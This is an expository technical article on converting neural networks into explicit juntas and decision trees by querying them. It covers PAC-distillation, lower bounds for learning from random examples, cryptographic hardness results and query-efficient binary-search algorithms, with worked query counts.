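# Converting neural networks into explicit juntas and decision trees by querying them: algorithms, query counts and hardness results

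## Background: queries, juntas, decision trees and the distillation problem

A neural network computes an output from an input through many multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, using numbers called weights that are set during training. Anyone who can run the network can see its output on a chosen input, but the rule behind the outputs is much harder to find, and reading the weights rarely helps. Sometimes the rule is simple even though the network is large. For example, a network with millions of weights and a hundred inputs may have learned a function that depends on only three of those inputs.

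Model distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it well. The practice goes back to work from 2006 on "model compression", which aimed to fit the behaviour of a large ensemble into a single small model, and reducing computation is still a common reason for it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) also describes a use in interpretability, where people convert a black box into a model from a transparent class and study that model instead. Juntas and decision trees are two such classes. Learning theorists have worked on both for decades, so a good deal is known about the resources the conversion requires.

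The theory simplifies a neural network to a function f from {0,1}^d to {0,1}, which takes d bits as input and outputs one bit. Applying a threshold turns a network that outputs a score into such a function. With d = 100 there are 2^100 possible inputs, more than 10^30, so running the network on all of them to write out the function is infeasible.

### Juntas and decision trees

Suppose a network with 100 input variables outputs x7 when x3 is 1 and x20 when x3 is 0. *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)* defines a variable as relevant if there are two inputs that differ only in that variable and have different outputs. The variable x7 is relevant because flipping it flips the output when x3 is 1, even though it has no effect when x3 is 0. The variables x3 and x20 are also relevant, and the other 97 are not.

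A k-junta is a Boolean function (bits in, one bit out) with at most k relevant variables, so the example is a 3-junta. To write a k-junta out explicitly, one lists its relevant variables and adds a truth table with one row for each of their 2^k settings. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017) uses the same representation. For the example it looks like this:

| x3 | x7 | x20 | output |
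|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A decision tree expresses a function as a sequence of tests. Each internal node tests one variable and sends the input left or right according to its value, and each leaf carries an output bit. A tree for the example tests x3 at the root, then tests x20 if x3 is 0 or x7 if x3 is 1, and outputs the second bit it reads. It has four leaves, and its depth, the largest number of tests on any path, is 2. Papers measure size differently. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts leaves, which gives 4 here, while Boix-Adserà counts all nodes, which gives 7. A tree with s leaves has s − 1 internal nodes, so the node count is always less than twice the leaf count.

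Every k-junta has a decision tree of depth k with 2^k leaves, which tests all k variables in a fixed order. A much smaller tree is often enough. The function that outputs 1 only when twenty particular inputs are all 1 has a truth table with 1,048,576 rows, but a tree that tests the inputs one after another and outputs 0 at the first zero needs only 21 leaves. A tree for the parity of twenty inputs (whether the number of ones is odd) needs all 1,048,576 leaves, because no path can stop before it has read all twenty bits.

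People want these forms because a person can check them by hand. To see why a tree gave a certain output, one follows a single path and reads the tests along it. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, call decision trees the gold standard of interpretability and cite an influential survey of statistical models that graded them "A+". They add that trees are interpretable only to the extent that they are small. Size matters because every Boolean function on d bits can be written as a tree that tests all d variables and has 2^d leaves, but such a tree is no easier to read than the network it came from.

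A network *implicitly computes* a junta or tree when the two give the same output on every input, though the junta or tree is not explicit in the network's weights. The conversion problem is to construct the explicit junta or tree from the network.

### Random examples, queries and weights

The difficulty of the conversion depends on what information the algorithm can get about f. The weakest source is random examples, which are pairs (x, f(x)) with x drawn from a probability distribution D that the algorithm neither controls nor knows. Testing directly whether x7 is relevant would take two examples that differ only in x7. If the 100 bits are uniformly random, a given pair of examples has that property with probability 2^−100. An algorithm limited to random examples therefore has to look for statistical evidence across many examples that x7 is relevant, and for some functions that evidence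 is very weak.

The same test is easy with queries. A query means choosing any input and observing the network's output, without seeing its weights or activations (the values at its internal units). Learning theorists call this a membership query. Two queries that hold x3 at 1 and flip x7 show that x7 is relevant. Servedio notes that Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded the field, proposed such black-box queries. Valiant imagined a learner questioning an expert, but Koch and colleagues point out that the framework applies equally well to converting an accurate but inscrutable model into an intelligible one. Each query to a network requires one evaluation, which takes some time T.

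Queries do not show which inputs turn up in practice, so many query algorithms also receive random samples from D. Nor can a modest number of queries rule out rare exceptions. If a network outputs 0 everywhere except on one input out of 2^100, a million queries will almost certainly miss the exception. Guarantees for query algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the network computes a small junta or a small tree. In a k-junta, each row of the truth table over the k relevant variables covers a 2^−k share of all inputs, so when k is small an exception cannot be confined to a single input.

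The richest access is to the network's weights. Someone who has the weights can run the network, so every query algorithm still works, and can also read the activations. Since the weights determine f completely, the remaining question is whether an algorithm can turn them into a short, readable description of f in reasonable time.

### From PAC learning to PAC-distillation

Valiant's 1984 paper also introduced the standard definition of learning from examples, *probably approximately correct* or PAC learning. It involves a class F of functions that might be the true one, and a class G of hypotheses that the algorithm may output. Some function f in F is the target. The algorithm receives a sample S of n inputs, each an independent draw from D, and the list L of their labels under f. It outputs a hypothesis g in G, and the error of g is the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) on a fresh draw x from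 D. An algorithm A learns F if, for every f in F and every distribution D,

Pr[ error of A(S, L) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The definition needs the error ε because a finite sample may miss rare cases, and the failure probability δ because the sample may, by bad luck, be unrepresentative.

Servedio illustrates the definition with conjunctions, functions such as "x1 and not x4 and x9". The algorithm starts from the conjunction of all 2d literals (each variable and its negation). For every example with label 1, it removes the literals that are false on that example, since the target cannot contain them. The remaining literals form the hypothesis. For any algorithm that finds a hypothesis in a finite class G consistent with its sample, (1/ε)(ln|G| + ln(1/δ)) examples suffice, where |G| is the number of hypotheses in the class. There are 3^d conjunctions, so for d = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01 the bound is about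 11,400 examples, compared with 2^100 possible inputs.

Boix-Adserà's definition of PAC-distillation changes one thing. The source model f is itself an input to the algorithm, in place of the labels:

Pr[ error of A(S, f) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

again for every distribution D and every f in F. F is now the source class, for instance networks that implicitly compute a decision tree of a certain size, and G is the target class, for instance explicitly written trees of that size. If the source is a neural network, the algorithm receives its weights. An *agnostic* variant covers sources that no member of G matches exactly. The closest earlier setting, the Known-Labeling-Classifier-Learning model of 2011, also supplies the labels and withholds the distribution, but it allows any labelling function at all as the source.

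Distillation is no harder than learning, because an algorithm that is given f can use it to label a sample and then run any PAC learner on that sample. Le and Weber (2026) make the same observation in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, where they apply the definition to a different target class, graph neural networks, which process data laid out as nodes and links. The interesting question is how much easier distillation is than learning.

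Distillation is trivial when the source and target classes are the same, because the algorithm can simply return f. This requires the two classes to represent their functions in the same way. Networks that implicitly compute 3-juntas and explicit 3-juntas are the same set of functions, but the network is given as a long vector of weights and the explicit junta as three variable names and an eight-row truth table. Converting the weights into the table takes nontrivial computation.

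The other difficulty is statistical, since D is unknown. Pruning a branch of a large tree may change the output on one input in a thousand or on half of them, depending on which inputs are likely under D, and an algorithm needs samples to estimate that fraction. Boix-Adserà proves that whenever a source class can be distilled to arbitrary accuracy, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough, however large the two classes are (the proof covers countable classes). Juntas require no samples, because queries recover the function exactly, in time polynomial in d and 2^k. But the general sample bound doesn't come with an efficient algorithm, and the difficulty of distillation is mostly computing time.

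### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and proper learning

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Searching every set of k variables out of d takes roughly d^k steps, which is polynomial in d for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. At d = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10^20 steps before constant factors, whereas 2^k is only 1,024. When the output is a truth table, a running time polynomial in d and 2^k is the most one can reasonably ask for, because writing down 2^k rows already takes 2^k steps.

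Many problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but no known method finds such a group significantly faster than trying every possible group. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the confidence level at 96% in November 2026.

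An NP-hard problem does not necessarily need exponential time. Many researchers used to assume that the standard NP-hard problem 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of the variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true, does need it. In October 2026 OpenAI proved this assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm is faster than any exponential c^n with c > 1, where n is the number of variables, but still far slower than polynomial time, and it brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman. NP-hardness also concerns worst cases, and Fortnow allows that P ≠ NP could hold while practical solvers do well on the instances people care about.

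The difficulty of a learning problem can depend on what the learner is allowed to output. *Proper* learning requires a hypothesis from the target class: if the target is a tree with s leaves, the output must be a tree with at most s leaves. *Weakly proper* learning accepts a larger tree. *Improper* learning accepts any function that predicts well and is fast to evaluate. Improper learning is pointless for someone who already has the network, because the network is itself a fast predictor with error zero. Distilling it into something readable therefore requires proper learning, or weakly proper learning that keeps the tree small. For someone who has only random examples, any good predictor would be progress. However, Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, shows under cryptographic assumptions that even improper learning from random examples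 can take more than polynomial time, for juntas with fewer than log d relevant variables and for trees of matching size.

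## What it costs to learn juntas and trees from random examples

A learner that cannot choose the network's inputs can still recover a k-junta by exhaustive search. For each set of k variables, it checks whether any two examples agree on all k variables but have different labels. If no such pair exists, some function of those variables fits the data, and the learner writes out its truth table, filling any row that no example covers with arbitrary bits.

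The search needs few examples but a lot of time. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k of the d variables, which is why the running time is roughly d^k, and each choice has 2^(2^k) possible truth tables. With d = 100, k = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the sample bound from the previous section is about 74,500 examples, but there are about 1.7 × 10^13 sets of variables to check. The search works for any input distribution D, and Servedio reports that nobody has found a faster algorithm that does. The faster algorithms assume something about D, usually that all inputs are equally likely.

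### Correlations, and why parity has none

Testing the variables one at a time is a shortcut, but it can miss relevant ones. In the earlier example, the function outputs x7 when x3 is 1 and x20 when x3 is 0. On uniformly random inputs, the output equals each of x7 and x20 three quarters of the time. An irrelevant variable matches the output half the time, so a few hundred examples are enough to pick out x7 and x20. But x3 also matches the output only half the time. The learner can detect x3 by keeping only the examples with x7 = 1. Among these, the output is always 1 when x3 is 1, and 1 only half the time when x3 is 0.

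Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003) prove in *Learning Juntas* that any algorithm that can find one relevant variable can be used to find them all, by fixing the variables already found and running it again on the examples that match each setting. This repetition multiplies the running time by only a factor polynomial in 2^k. Single-variable tests are enough for every monotone function (one whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input rises from 0 to 1) and for all but a fraction of roughly k/2^(k/2) of the functions on k variables. Learning these juntas takes time polynomial in d and 2^k.

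Parity is the difficult exception. Suppose the output is the parity of x3, x7 and x20. Whatever the value of x3, the other two bits make the output 0 or 1 equally often, so x3 looks irrelevant. Any two of the variables also look irrelevant together, because the third still decides the output. In a parity of k bits, only the full set of k variables correlates with the output, so a learner that looks for correlations has to search the sets of size k until it finds the right one.

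### The statistical-query lower bound

Michael Kearns's statistical-query model lets us prove that no other way of using averages avoids this work. In a statistical query, the learner specifies a property of labelled examples, such as "x3 differs from x7 and the label is 1", and a tolerance τ, and receives the probability of that property to within τ. The query does not evaluate the network on a chosen input. Servedio notes that most of the standard PAC algorithms have statistical-query versions, which also work when random noise flips some of the labels.

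Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so an average that helps to detect one of them says almost nothing about the others. From an earlier theorem of this type, Mossel and colleagues derive that a learner for k-juntas on uniform inputs which makes q statistical queries must satisfy

q/τ² ≥ C(d, k).

Estimating a probability to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, so the left side is roughly the total work. For d = 100 and k = 10, it is at least 1.7 × 10^13. The bound doesn't rest on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. Beretta (2025) points out in *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* that neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent run into the same d^k barrier on sparse parities.

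The same difficulty applies to trees. *Open Problem* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) cites a lower bound of d^Ω(log s) statistical queries for learning trees with s leaves. It adds that even outside the statistical query model, a polynomial-time tree learner that used only random examples would be a breakthrough, because every junta with log d relevant variables is a tree with at most d leaves.

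### Parities without noise are easy

The lower bound applies only to algorithms that work with averages. Without noise, an algorithm can learn a parity quickly by solving linear equations modulo 2. Each variable has an unknown that is 1 if the variable belongs to the parity and 0 if it doesn't, and each example supplies one equation. Slightly more than d random examples almost always determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about a million steps when d = 100.

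This method fails when even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, because elimination adds equations together and the errors accumulate. For parities of any size with a constant noise rate, the best known algorithm takes time 2^O(d/log d). Bshouty and Haddad (2024), in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning*, describe a substantial improvement on that exponent as a long-standing open problem. A deterministic network labels its inputs without noise, so elimination still works on a network that computes a pure parity. A function has to be more complicated than a parity to resist both correlation tests and algebraic methods.

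### Faster algorithms for uniform examples

Mossel and colleagues combined the two methods. Every Boolean function equals a sum modulo 2 of products of variables. The three-bit parity, x3 + x7 + x20, has degree 1, and the earlier example, x20 + x3·x7 + x3·x20, has degree 2. If the degree is at most a, the learner can treat each of the roughly d^a possible products as a new variable. The function is then a parity of these new variables, and elimination finds it in about d^(ωa) steps. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, so multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N^ω steps, and ω was known to be below 2.376 in 2003.

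Their main theorem shows that no junta is bad for both methods. If the function outputs 0 and 1 equally often and has no correlation with any set of fewer than t variables, its degree is at most k − t, unless it is a parity. If it outputs one value more often than the other, it must correlate with some set of at most 2k/3 variables. The algorithm therefore searches for correlations with sets of up to about 0.7k variables and, if it finds none, solves for a polynomial of degree about 0.3k. Each step takes roughly d^(0.7k) time.

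Windows on Theory's *Learning Juntas* (2012) gives the example of the majority vote of 2k/3 bits, added modulo 2 to the parity of the other k/3. This function has no correlation with any set of fewer than k/3 variables, so the correlation search can find nothing until it reaches sets of that size. The learner in this problem knows the function and lacks only the positions of its inputs, yet the post mentions a cash reward for anyone who can locate the relevant bits in less than d^(k/3) time.

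*Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* (Gregory Valiant, 2012) lowered the general bound to d^(0.6k). When the k variables of a noisy parity are split into two halves, multiplying the label by the parity of one half (with bits written as +1 and −1) gives a value that matches the parity of the other half more often than chance. The problem becomes finding a correlated pair among about d^(k/2) columns of data, and fast matrix multiplication finds such a pair without comparing every two columns. A refinement learns noisy parities and noisy juntas in under d^(0.8k) time. For noiseless juntas, Valiant used it to replace the brute-force part of the earlier algorithm, lowering the exponent to 0.6k.

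Learning noisy parities is relevant to learning juntas even when the labels contain no noise. On uniform inputs, a k-junta is a weighted sum of at most 2^k parities, and when a learner looks for one of them, the rest behave much like noise. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues used this to reduce junta learning to learning noisy sparse parities, so any faster algorithm for noisy sparse parities would also speed up junta learning. The reduction does not show that juntas are as hard to learn as noisy parities.

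According to Beretta, d^(0.6k) was still the best known bound in 2025. Each additional relevant variable multiplies this bound by d^0.6 (about 16 for d = 100 and about 4,000 for d = 1,000,000) but only doubles the length of the truth table.

### Learning trees through their rank

The standard algorithm for learning decision trees from random examples, published by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler in 1989, depends on a measure called rank. A leaf has rank 0. If a node's two subtrees have different ranks, the node takes the larger one, and if they have equal rank, it takes that rank plus one. The 21-leaf tree that outputs 1 only when twenty inputs are all 1 has rank 1, since every test has a leaf on one side. The full tree for the parity of twenty bits has rank 20. Raising the rank by one requires two subtrees of the previous rank, which at least doubles the number of leaves, so a tree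 with s leaves has rank at most log s (logarithms here are to base 2).

To look for a tree of rank at most R that fits a sample, the algorithm first checks whether all labels agree, in which case it returns a leaf. Otherwise it tries each variable as the root, which splits the sample in two, and looks for a tree of rank R − 1 that fits either side. Once it finds one, it keeps that variable as the root and looks for a tree of rank R that fits the other side. If that search fails, no tree of rank R fits the whole sample, because such a tree would also fit that side. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to try every combination of variables.

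Servedio gives the running time on m examples as O(m·(d + 1)^(2R)), where d is the number of variables and R is the tree's rank. For a tree with s leaves, this is d^O(log s) if m is also d^O(log s). The algorithm works under any distribution, but even a 16-leaf tree on 100 variables can have rank 4, which makes the bound about 10^16 steps per example.

The tree this algorithm returns may also be far too large to read, because the algorithm limits the tree's rank rather than its size. A tree of rank 4 on 100 variables can have over four million leaves. Blanc and colleagues list the general output size as d^O(log s), so the learner is only weakly proper. For uniform inputs, they also list a 2002 algorithm by Dinesh Mehta and Vijay Raghavan that returns a tree of size s. It solves the problem for every way of fixing up to O(log s) variables and combines the answers, also in time d^O(log s).

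### Evidence that no fast learner exists

The statistical-query bound doesn't rule out algebraic methods, so ruling out every polynomial-time learner requires a computational hardness assumption. Beretta cites a d^Ω(k) lower bound for learning juntas under arbitrary distributions, which assumes the randomized exponential-time hypothesis. That hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI disproved in October 2026, so this argument no longer establishes the bound.

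Vardi's November 2026 result assumes the hardness of a different problem, *learning with errors* (LWE), which underlies much of modern cryptography. An LWE instance is a list of linear equations modulo a number q, all with the same secret solution and each with a small random error. The task is to distinguish such a list from one with random right-hand sides. LWE resembles noisy parity with a larger modulus. For a secret of n numbers, Vardi sets q = n² and uses on the order of n log n equations. The paper's stronger assumption is that no algorithm succeeds in time 2^o(n). Its weaker assumption rules out only time 2^O(n^β), for a single fixed β between 1/2 and 1.

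Under the stronger assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns k-juntas, or trees with up to 2^k leaves, once k grows faster than log log d · log log log d. Under the weaker one, the threshold for k is on the order of (log d)^(1/β − 1) · (log log d)², which for β = 2/3 is √(log d) · (log log d)². Both thresholds are well below log d. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson had earlier proved hardness for juntas with log d variables, but their result required two assumptions they had introduced themselves.

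Vardi also bounds how much time is needed. For juntas with log d relevant variables and trees with at most d leaves, the stronger assumption excludes any running time of the form

d^o(log d/(log log d)²),

while brute force and the Ehrenfeucht–Haussler algorithm take d^O(log d). The two exponents differ only by a factor of (log log d)². These are statements about growth, and they give no usable figure for a particular network. At d = 1,000,000, the expression log d/(log log d)² is only about 1.

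The proof shows that a junta learner could break an encryption scheme due to Oded Regev and thereby solve LWE. The scheme's public key is an LWE instance, and anyone who has it can encrypt random bits. Each ciphertext, paired with its bit, is a labelled example of the decryption function, so a learner that predicts the bits of new ciphertexts breaks the scheme. Ordinary decryption depends on the whole ciphertext, which would make it a very large junta. Vardi therefore splits the ciphertext into blocks and replaces each block with a table of the values it would contribute to decryption under every possible value of the corresponding piece of the secret key. Decryption then needs only one further number and the entry in each table that matches the true key, so finding the relevant variables amounts to finding the key. With J blocks and suitable rounding, decryption depends on about J log J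 bits of a very long input.

The result covers improper learners, including one that trains a second network to imitate the first, because the learner only has to predict bits. It does not cover learners that make queries. Someone who holds only the public key can label ciphertexts they made themselves but cannot label an input that the learner picks, and juntas are easy to learn with queries. The proof also does not cover uniform inputs, because the tables are highly structured. Vardi lists hardness for uniform examples as an open question.

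Another late-2026 result is a quantum attack on a problem related to the one Vardi assumes is hard. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic released four papers on lattice-based encryption on 30 November. One gives a new quantum attack on two encryption standards, and the other three support the security of such systems. *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (Naru News, 2026) says the attack targets Module-LWE, a structured variant of LWE. The attack doesn't contradict Vardi's assumptions, because they concern ordinary LWE and rule out only non-quantum algorithms.

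### Distributions that make juntas easy

When inputs are uniform, a parity of several bits has no correlation with any one of them, but a small bias in the inputs creates one. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.6. The parity of x3, x7 and x20 is then 1 with probability 0.52 when x3 is 1, and 0.48 when x3 is 0, so a single-variable test can find x3. Mossel and colleagues showed that when the bits are independent, every relevant variable has some correlation with the output for almost every choice of biases. That correlation can be tiny. For a parity of ten bits with the same bias, the gap between the two probabilities falls from 0.04 to about 5 × 10^−7, and detecting it takes trillions of examples.

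Real inputs are rarely independent, so an irrelevant variable may correlate with the label only because it correlates with a relevant one. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, address this problem for distributions described by a graph, in which each variable is independent of the rest once its neighbours are fixed. Their algorithm fixes a variable's neighbours and then measures the correlation between that variable and the label. This correlation is zero for an irrelevant variable, however the neighbours are set. If a small random perturbation has shifted the variables' individual biases, a relevant variable very probably has a measurable correlation under at least one setting of its neighbours.

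The algorithm recovers the junta exactly in polynomial time when k and the number of neighbours per variable are both O(log d) and the dependence between variables is bounded. It needs the graph showing which variables are neighbours, which existing methods can estimate from unlabelled data. The number of examples grows as a power of (1/σ)^k, where σ is the size of the perturbation, so it can be very large even when it is polynomial.

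This does not conflict with Vardi's theorem. In the distributions that Chandrasekaran and Klivans consider, every variable keeps some randomness even when all the others are fixed, but some entries in Vardi's tables are constant, such as the one for an all-zero piece of the key. The hardness of learning juntas from random examples therefore depends heavily on the distribution, which a learner that has only the examples cannot change.

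## How queries recover a junta step by step

A learner that can query the network can construct two inputs that differ in a single variable instead of waiting for such a pair to appear. The obvious method is to take a random input and flip each variable in turn. For a network with d = 10,000 inputs, this takes 10,001 queries and finds only the variables that matter at that input. In the earlier example, where the output is x7 when x3 is 1 and x20 when x3 is 0, flipping x20 doesn't change the output when x3 = 1, so the learner would have to go through all the variables again from other starting points. Changing thousands of variables at once, and looking for the cause only if the output changes, takes far fewer queries.

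The algorithm keeps a set V of the relevant variables it has found so far. V starts empty.

1. Draw a random input a, and a second input b that copies a on V and has fresh random values everywhere else. Query both. Repeat with new pairs until the two outputs differ.
2. Move from a to b by halves, in a binary search that ends at one relevant variable outside V. Add that variable to V.
3. Go back to step 1. If m pairs in a row give equal outputs, stop and treat V as complete.
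4. Query every setting of the variables in V, with all other variables at 0, and write the outputs down as a truth table.

*Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) gives pseudocode for a version of the first three steps. It is used there in a tester, an algorithm that decides whether an unknown function belongs to a class, such as the k-juntas, or is far from every function in that class.

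### Finding one variable by halving

Suppose two inputs a and b both have x3 = 1 and differ in eight variables: x2, x7, x11, x20, x34, x58, x71 and x90. The output is 0 on a and 1 on b. The learner builds a mixed input that copies b on the first four of these variables and a on everything else, and queries it. If the output is 1, the change from 0 to 1 must come from those four variables, and the learner can forget about the other four. The whole search takes three queries:

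| Query | Variables copied from b | Output | Variables still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2, x7, x11, x20 | 1 | x2, x7, x11, x20 |
| 2 | x2, x7 | 1 | x2, x7 |
| 3 | x2 | 0 | x7 |

The inputs of the second and third queries differ only in x7 and have different outputs, so x7 is relevant by definition.

This always works, because the output is a single bit. If f(a) and f(b) differ, the output on any mixed input must differ from one of them. The learner pairs the mixed input with whichever of a and b gives the other output, and the new pair differs in half as many variables. Nader Bshouty and Areej Costa state this result as Lemma 11 in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* and call it folklore. If the two inputs differ in y variables, about log y queries find a relevant one among them.

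The search works even if more than one of the differing variables is relevant. If a and b differ in x3 as well as x7 and x20, it still ends at one of the three, and which one depends on how the learner splits the variables. The variable it finds is always new, since a, b and every mixed input have the same values on V.

The search also produces what Bshouty and Haddad call a witness, an input on which flipping that one variable changes the output. With a witness for x7, two queries are enough to confirm that x7 matters to the network. A witness proves relevance for any function, whether or not it is a junta, so the algorithm never adds an irrelevant variable to V and can err only by stopping before it has found all the relevant ones.

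### How often a missing variable shows up

If V contains every relevant variable, a and b always have the same output. Otherwise, their outputs differ with probability at least 2^−k.

To prove this, suppose V contains v variables and u relevant variables are still missing, where u is at least 1 and u + v is at most k. Pick one of the missing variables. Because it is relevant, flipping it changes the output at some setting of all the relevant variables. A random input a matches that setting on V with probability 2^−v, and b then matches it on V too.

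With those v bits fixed, the output depends only on the u missing variables, and it takes both values. Let p be the share of their 2^u settings that give output 1. Both outputs occur at least once, so p lies between 2^−u and 1 − 2^−u. The values of a and b on the missing variables are independent, so the outputs differ with probability

2p(1 − p) ≥ 2 · 2^−u · (1 − 2^−u) ≥ 2^−u.

The last step holds because 1 − 2^−u is at least 1/2. Multiplying by 2^−v gives at least 2^−(u+v), which is at least 2^−k.

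No better bound holds for all juntas. Take the function that outputs 1 only when k particular variables are all 1, and suppose the learner has found all but one of them. The outputs on a and b differ exactly when the k − 1 known variables are all 1, which has probability 2^−(k−1), and the last variable takes different values in a and b, which has probability 1/2. The outputs therefore differ with probability exactly 2^−k.

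Parity is at the other extreme and is among the easiest functions to recover with queries, even though every correlation test on random examples fails on it. Until the learner has found all of its variables, half of all pairs disagree, so finding each one takes two pairs on average.

### When to stop

Call the time between one discovery and the next a phase. If a relevant variable is missing, the probability that m pairs in a row all agree is at most (1 − 2^−k)^m, which is less than e^(−m/2^k). A k-junta has at most k phases in which something is missing. The probability that the algorithm ever stops too early is therefore at most k · e^(−m/2^k), and this is no more than δ if

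m ≥ 2^k · ln(k/δ).

The learner needs to know k, or an upper bound on it, to set m. If this value is too small, the algorithm may miss variables that matter only on rare inputs.

How much such a miss matters depends on the inputs the network will receive. Bshouty and Haddad show that on the order of k/ε pairs are enough to find a set V such that giving every variable outside V a new random value changes the output with probability at most ε. Suppose the network outputs 1 only when twenty particular input bits are all 1, and the learner tries just a thousand pairs. It will almost certainly see no disagreement and conclude that the network always outputs 0. That conclusion is wrong on only one in 1,048,576 uniformly random inputs, but it would be useless if most inputs in practice had all twenty bits set to 1. For a k-junta, the probability of disagreement is either zero or at least 2^−k, so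 choosing ε below 2^−k rules out any error.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

For d = 10,000, k = 3 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives m = 8 · ln 300, which rounds up to 46 pairs per phase. Finding three variables takes three phases, and a fourth checks for any others. The fourth is unnecessary if the network is guaranteed to compute a 3-junta, but it takes at most 92 queries, and a disagreement in it would prove that the network is not a 3-junta. The four phases use at most 368 queries in total. Each of the three binary searches takes at most 14 more, since 2^14 is greater than 10,000, and the truth table takes 8. The total is at most 418 queries, whereas an exhaustive search would have to consider about 1.7 × 10^11 sets of three variables.

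Most runs need fewer, because a phase ends at the first disagreement. If the network computes the earlier example on 10,000 inputs, the first pair disagrees with probability 1/2. If the first search finds x7, the probability falls to 3/8 for later pairs, and then to 1/4 once the learner has also found x3. The learner needs fewer than nine pairs on average to find all three variables. The run uses about 160 queries, most of them in the final check.

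The cost rises quickly with k. These are the figures for larger juntas, again with d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01:

| k | Pairs per phase | Queries at most | Sets of k variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 418 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| 10 | 7,074 | about 157,000 | 2.7 × 10^33 |
| 20 | about 8 million | about 336 million | 4.0 × 10^61 |

If the network takes a millisecond per evaluation, the queries in the last row take about four days. The number of inputs has little effect on the query count by comparison. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million adds 18 queries to the first row, although it multiplies the number of triples by a million.

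### Using data to find disagreements sooner

The learner uses nearly all of the queries in the last row to look for pairs that disagree, and it can often find them faster if it has some real data. For the earlier network that outputs 1 only when twenty inputs are all 1, about two random pairs in a million disagree at the start. But if the learner has one example with output 1, it can keep that example's values on V and randomise the rest. As long as one of the twenty variables is missing from V, this changes the output to 0 at least half the time. The learner can then find all twenty variables among 10,000 inputs with about 300 queries.

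*Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (2025) builds a tester on the same step. The tester first divides the variables at random into on the order of k² blocks. It then draws a random input with output 1, randomises everything outside the part already found, and starts a binary search if the output falls to 0. Searching over blocks takes about log k queries instead of log d.

Data can also replace the stopping rule. Servedio describes junta learning in a model that adds *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a hypothesis and receives an input on which it is wrong, if there is one. For a junta, the natural hypothesis takes an input x, resets every variable outside V to 0, and predicts the network's output on the result. If the prediction is wrong, x and its reset copy agree on V but have different outputs, so the binary search between them finds a new relevant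 variable. The learner can therefore receive at most k wrong predictions.

Nobody can answer equivalence queries about a large network directly, but samples from the input distribution D are a good substitute. If the hypothesis matches the network on about (1/ε) · ln(k/δ) samples in a row, its error under D is very probably below ε. For k = 20 and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 760 samples per phase, compared with 8 million random pairs. The result may still have a small error, and the error bound applies only to inputs drawn from D.

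### The formal guarantee

Boix-Adserà states the result for neural networks as Proposition 3.2. Suppose each evaluation of the network takes time T. For any δ between 0 and 1, an algorithm can distill networks that implicitly compute k-juntas into explicit k-juntas with error ε = 0 and failure probability δ, using 0 samples, in time

O(T · k log d + T · 2^k log(1/δ)) + poly(2^k, d).

The first term covers the k binary searches. The second covers the truth table and the queries that expose the missing variables. The last covers the remaining work, such as writing out each input and comparing outputs. The algorithm needs no samples because the junta it returns is exact. It also doesn't use the network's weights, so the proposition doesn't specify an architecture.

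The algorithm above uses slightly too many queries to meet this bound, because it draws new pairs in every phase and so multiplies 2^k by k. Bshouty and Costa instead draw one random sample at the start and use it throughout. For each relevant variable, there are two settings of the relevant variables that differ only in that variable and give different outputs, which makes at most 2k settings in total. If the sample contains an input for each of these settings, then whenever V is missing a relevant variable, the sample contains two inputs that agree on V but have different outputs. The learner can find such a pair by grouping the sample by the values on V and looking for a group with both outputs.

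A random input has a given setting with probability at least 2^−k, so 2^k · ln(2k/δ) random inputs are enough. In the example with 10,000 input variables, that is 52 queries. Adding 42 for the searches and 8 for the truth table gives 102, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

Boix-Adserà's proof is a one-line citation of Bshouty and Costa's Theorem 13, with one network evaluation for each query. The theorem does not quite match the bound being proved, because it gives the term 2^k log(1/δ) only for δ up to 1/k and 2^k log k for larger δ. The difference doesn't matter for reliable answers, which require a small δ.

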